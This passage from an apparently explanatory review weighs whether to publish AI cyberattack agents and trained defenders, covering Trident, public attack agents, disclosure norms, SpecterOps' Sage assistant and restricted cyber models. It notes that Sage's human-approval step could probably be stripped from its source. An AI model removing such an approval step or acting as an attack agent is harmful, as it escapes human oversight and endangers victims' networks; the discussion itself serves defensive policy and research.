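Masukawa and colleagues released Trident's code and recorded episodes. They argue that tests against fixed attackers greatly underestimate how brittle defenders are, and that other researchers can use Trident to train more robust defenders. Researchers can also replace Trident's simulators with more realistic environments.

That flexibility also leads to the dual-use objection that a tool for improving defenses can equally improve attacks. Someone could connect the same training system to a realistic copy of a victim's network. Balassone and colleagues argue that AI agents already let individuals operate like state-sponsored groups, given the right models and setup. If so, publishing a better attack agent could help many people who could not have built one.

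Withholding attack agents also limits how widely defenses can be tested. Pasquini and colleagues found only three attack agents with public code. They suggest that so few are public because researchers fear misuse and companies want to avoid liability. They asked the developers of two other agents for their code, but neither team could share it at the time. The Mantis results therefore cover only public agents.

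The case for openness is stronger for Trident. Its programs direct simulated actions and contain no working exploits, and there seem to be no reinforcement learning defenders in production to attack. An intruder would gain little from the programs today. Their release was immediately useful because Rice and colleagues could write Wrecker in the same format, which helped to explain Trident's results.

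The balance is different for an agent that attacks real machines, or for a weakness in a product that customers already use. Researchers who find such a product weakness could tell the vendor first and delay publication, as they do with ordinary software flaws. But a blind spot may take longer to fix than a software bug, and retraining may leave a similar one behind.

Some companies have chosen intermediate arrangements. *Sage* (Van Tuyl, 2026) presents an open-source assistant from the security company SpecterOps that plans next steps for testers who already have access to a network. It waits for a person's approval, but anyone with the source code could probably remove that step. SpecterOps has also joined an OpenAI program that provides specialized cyber models for authorized security testing (SpecterOps, 2026). Restricted access makes misuse harder, but it also hinders outside researchers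 from checking results or building defenses.

Restrictions on the strongest models may give defenders only a limited head start. In mid-2026, AISI found that two leading models with publicly available weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps in ability.
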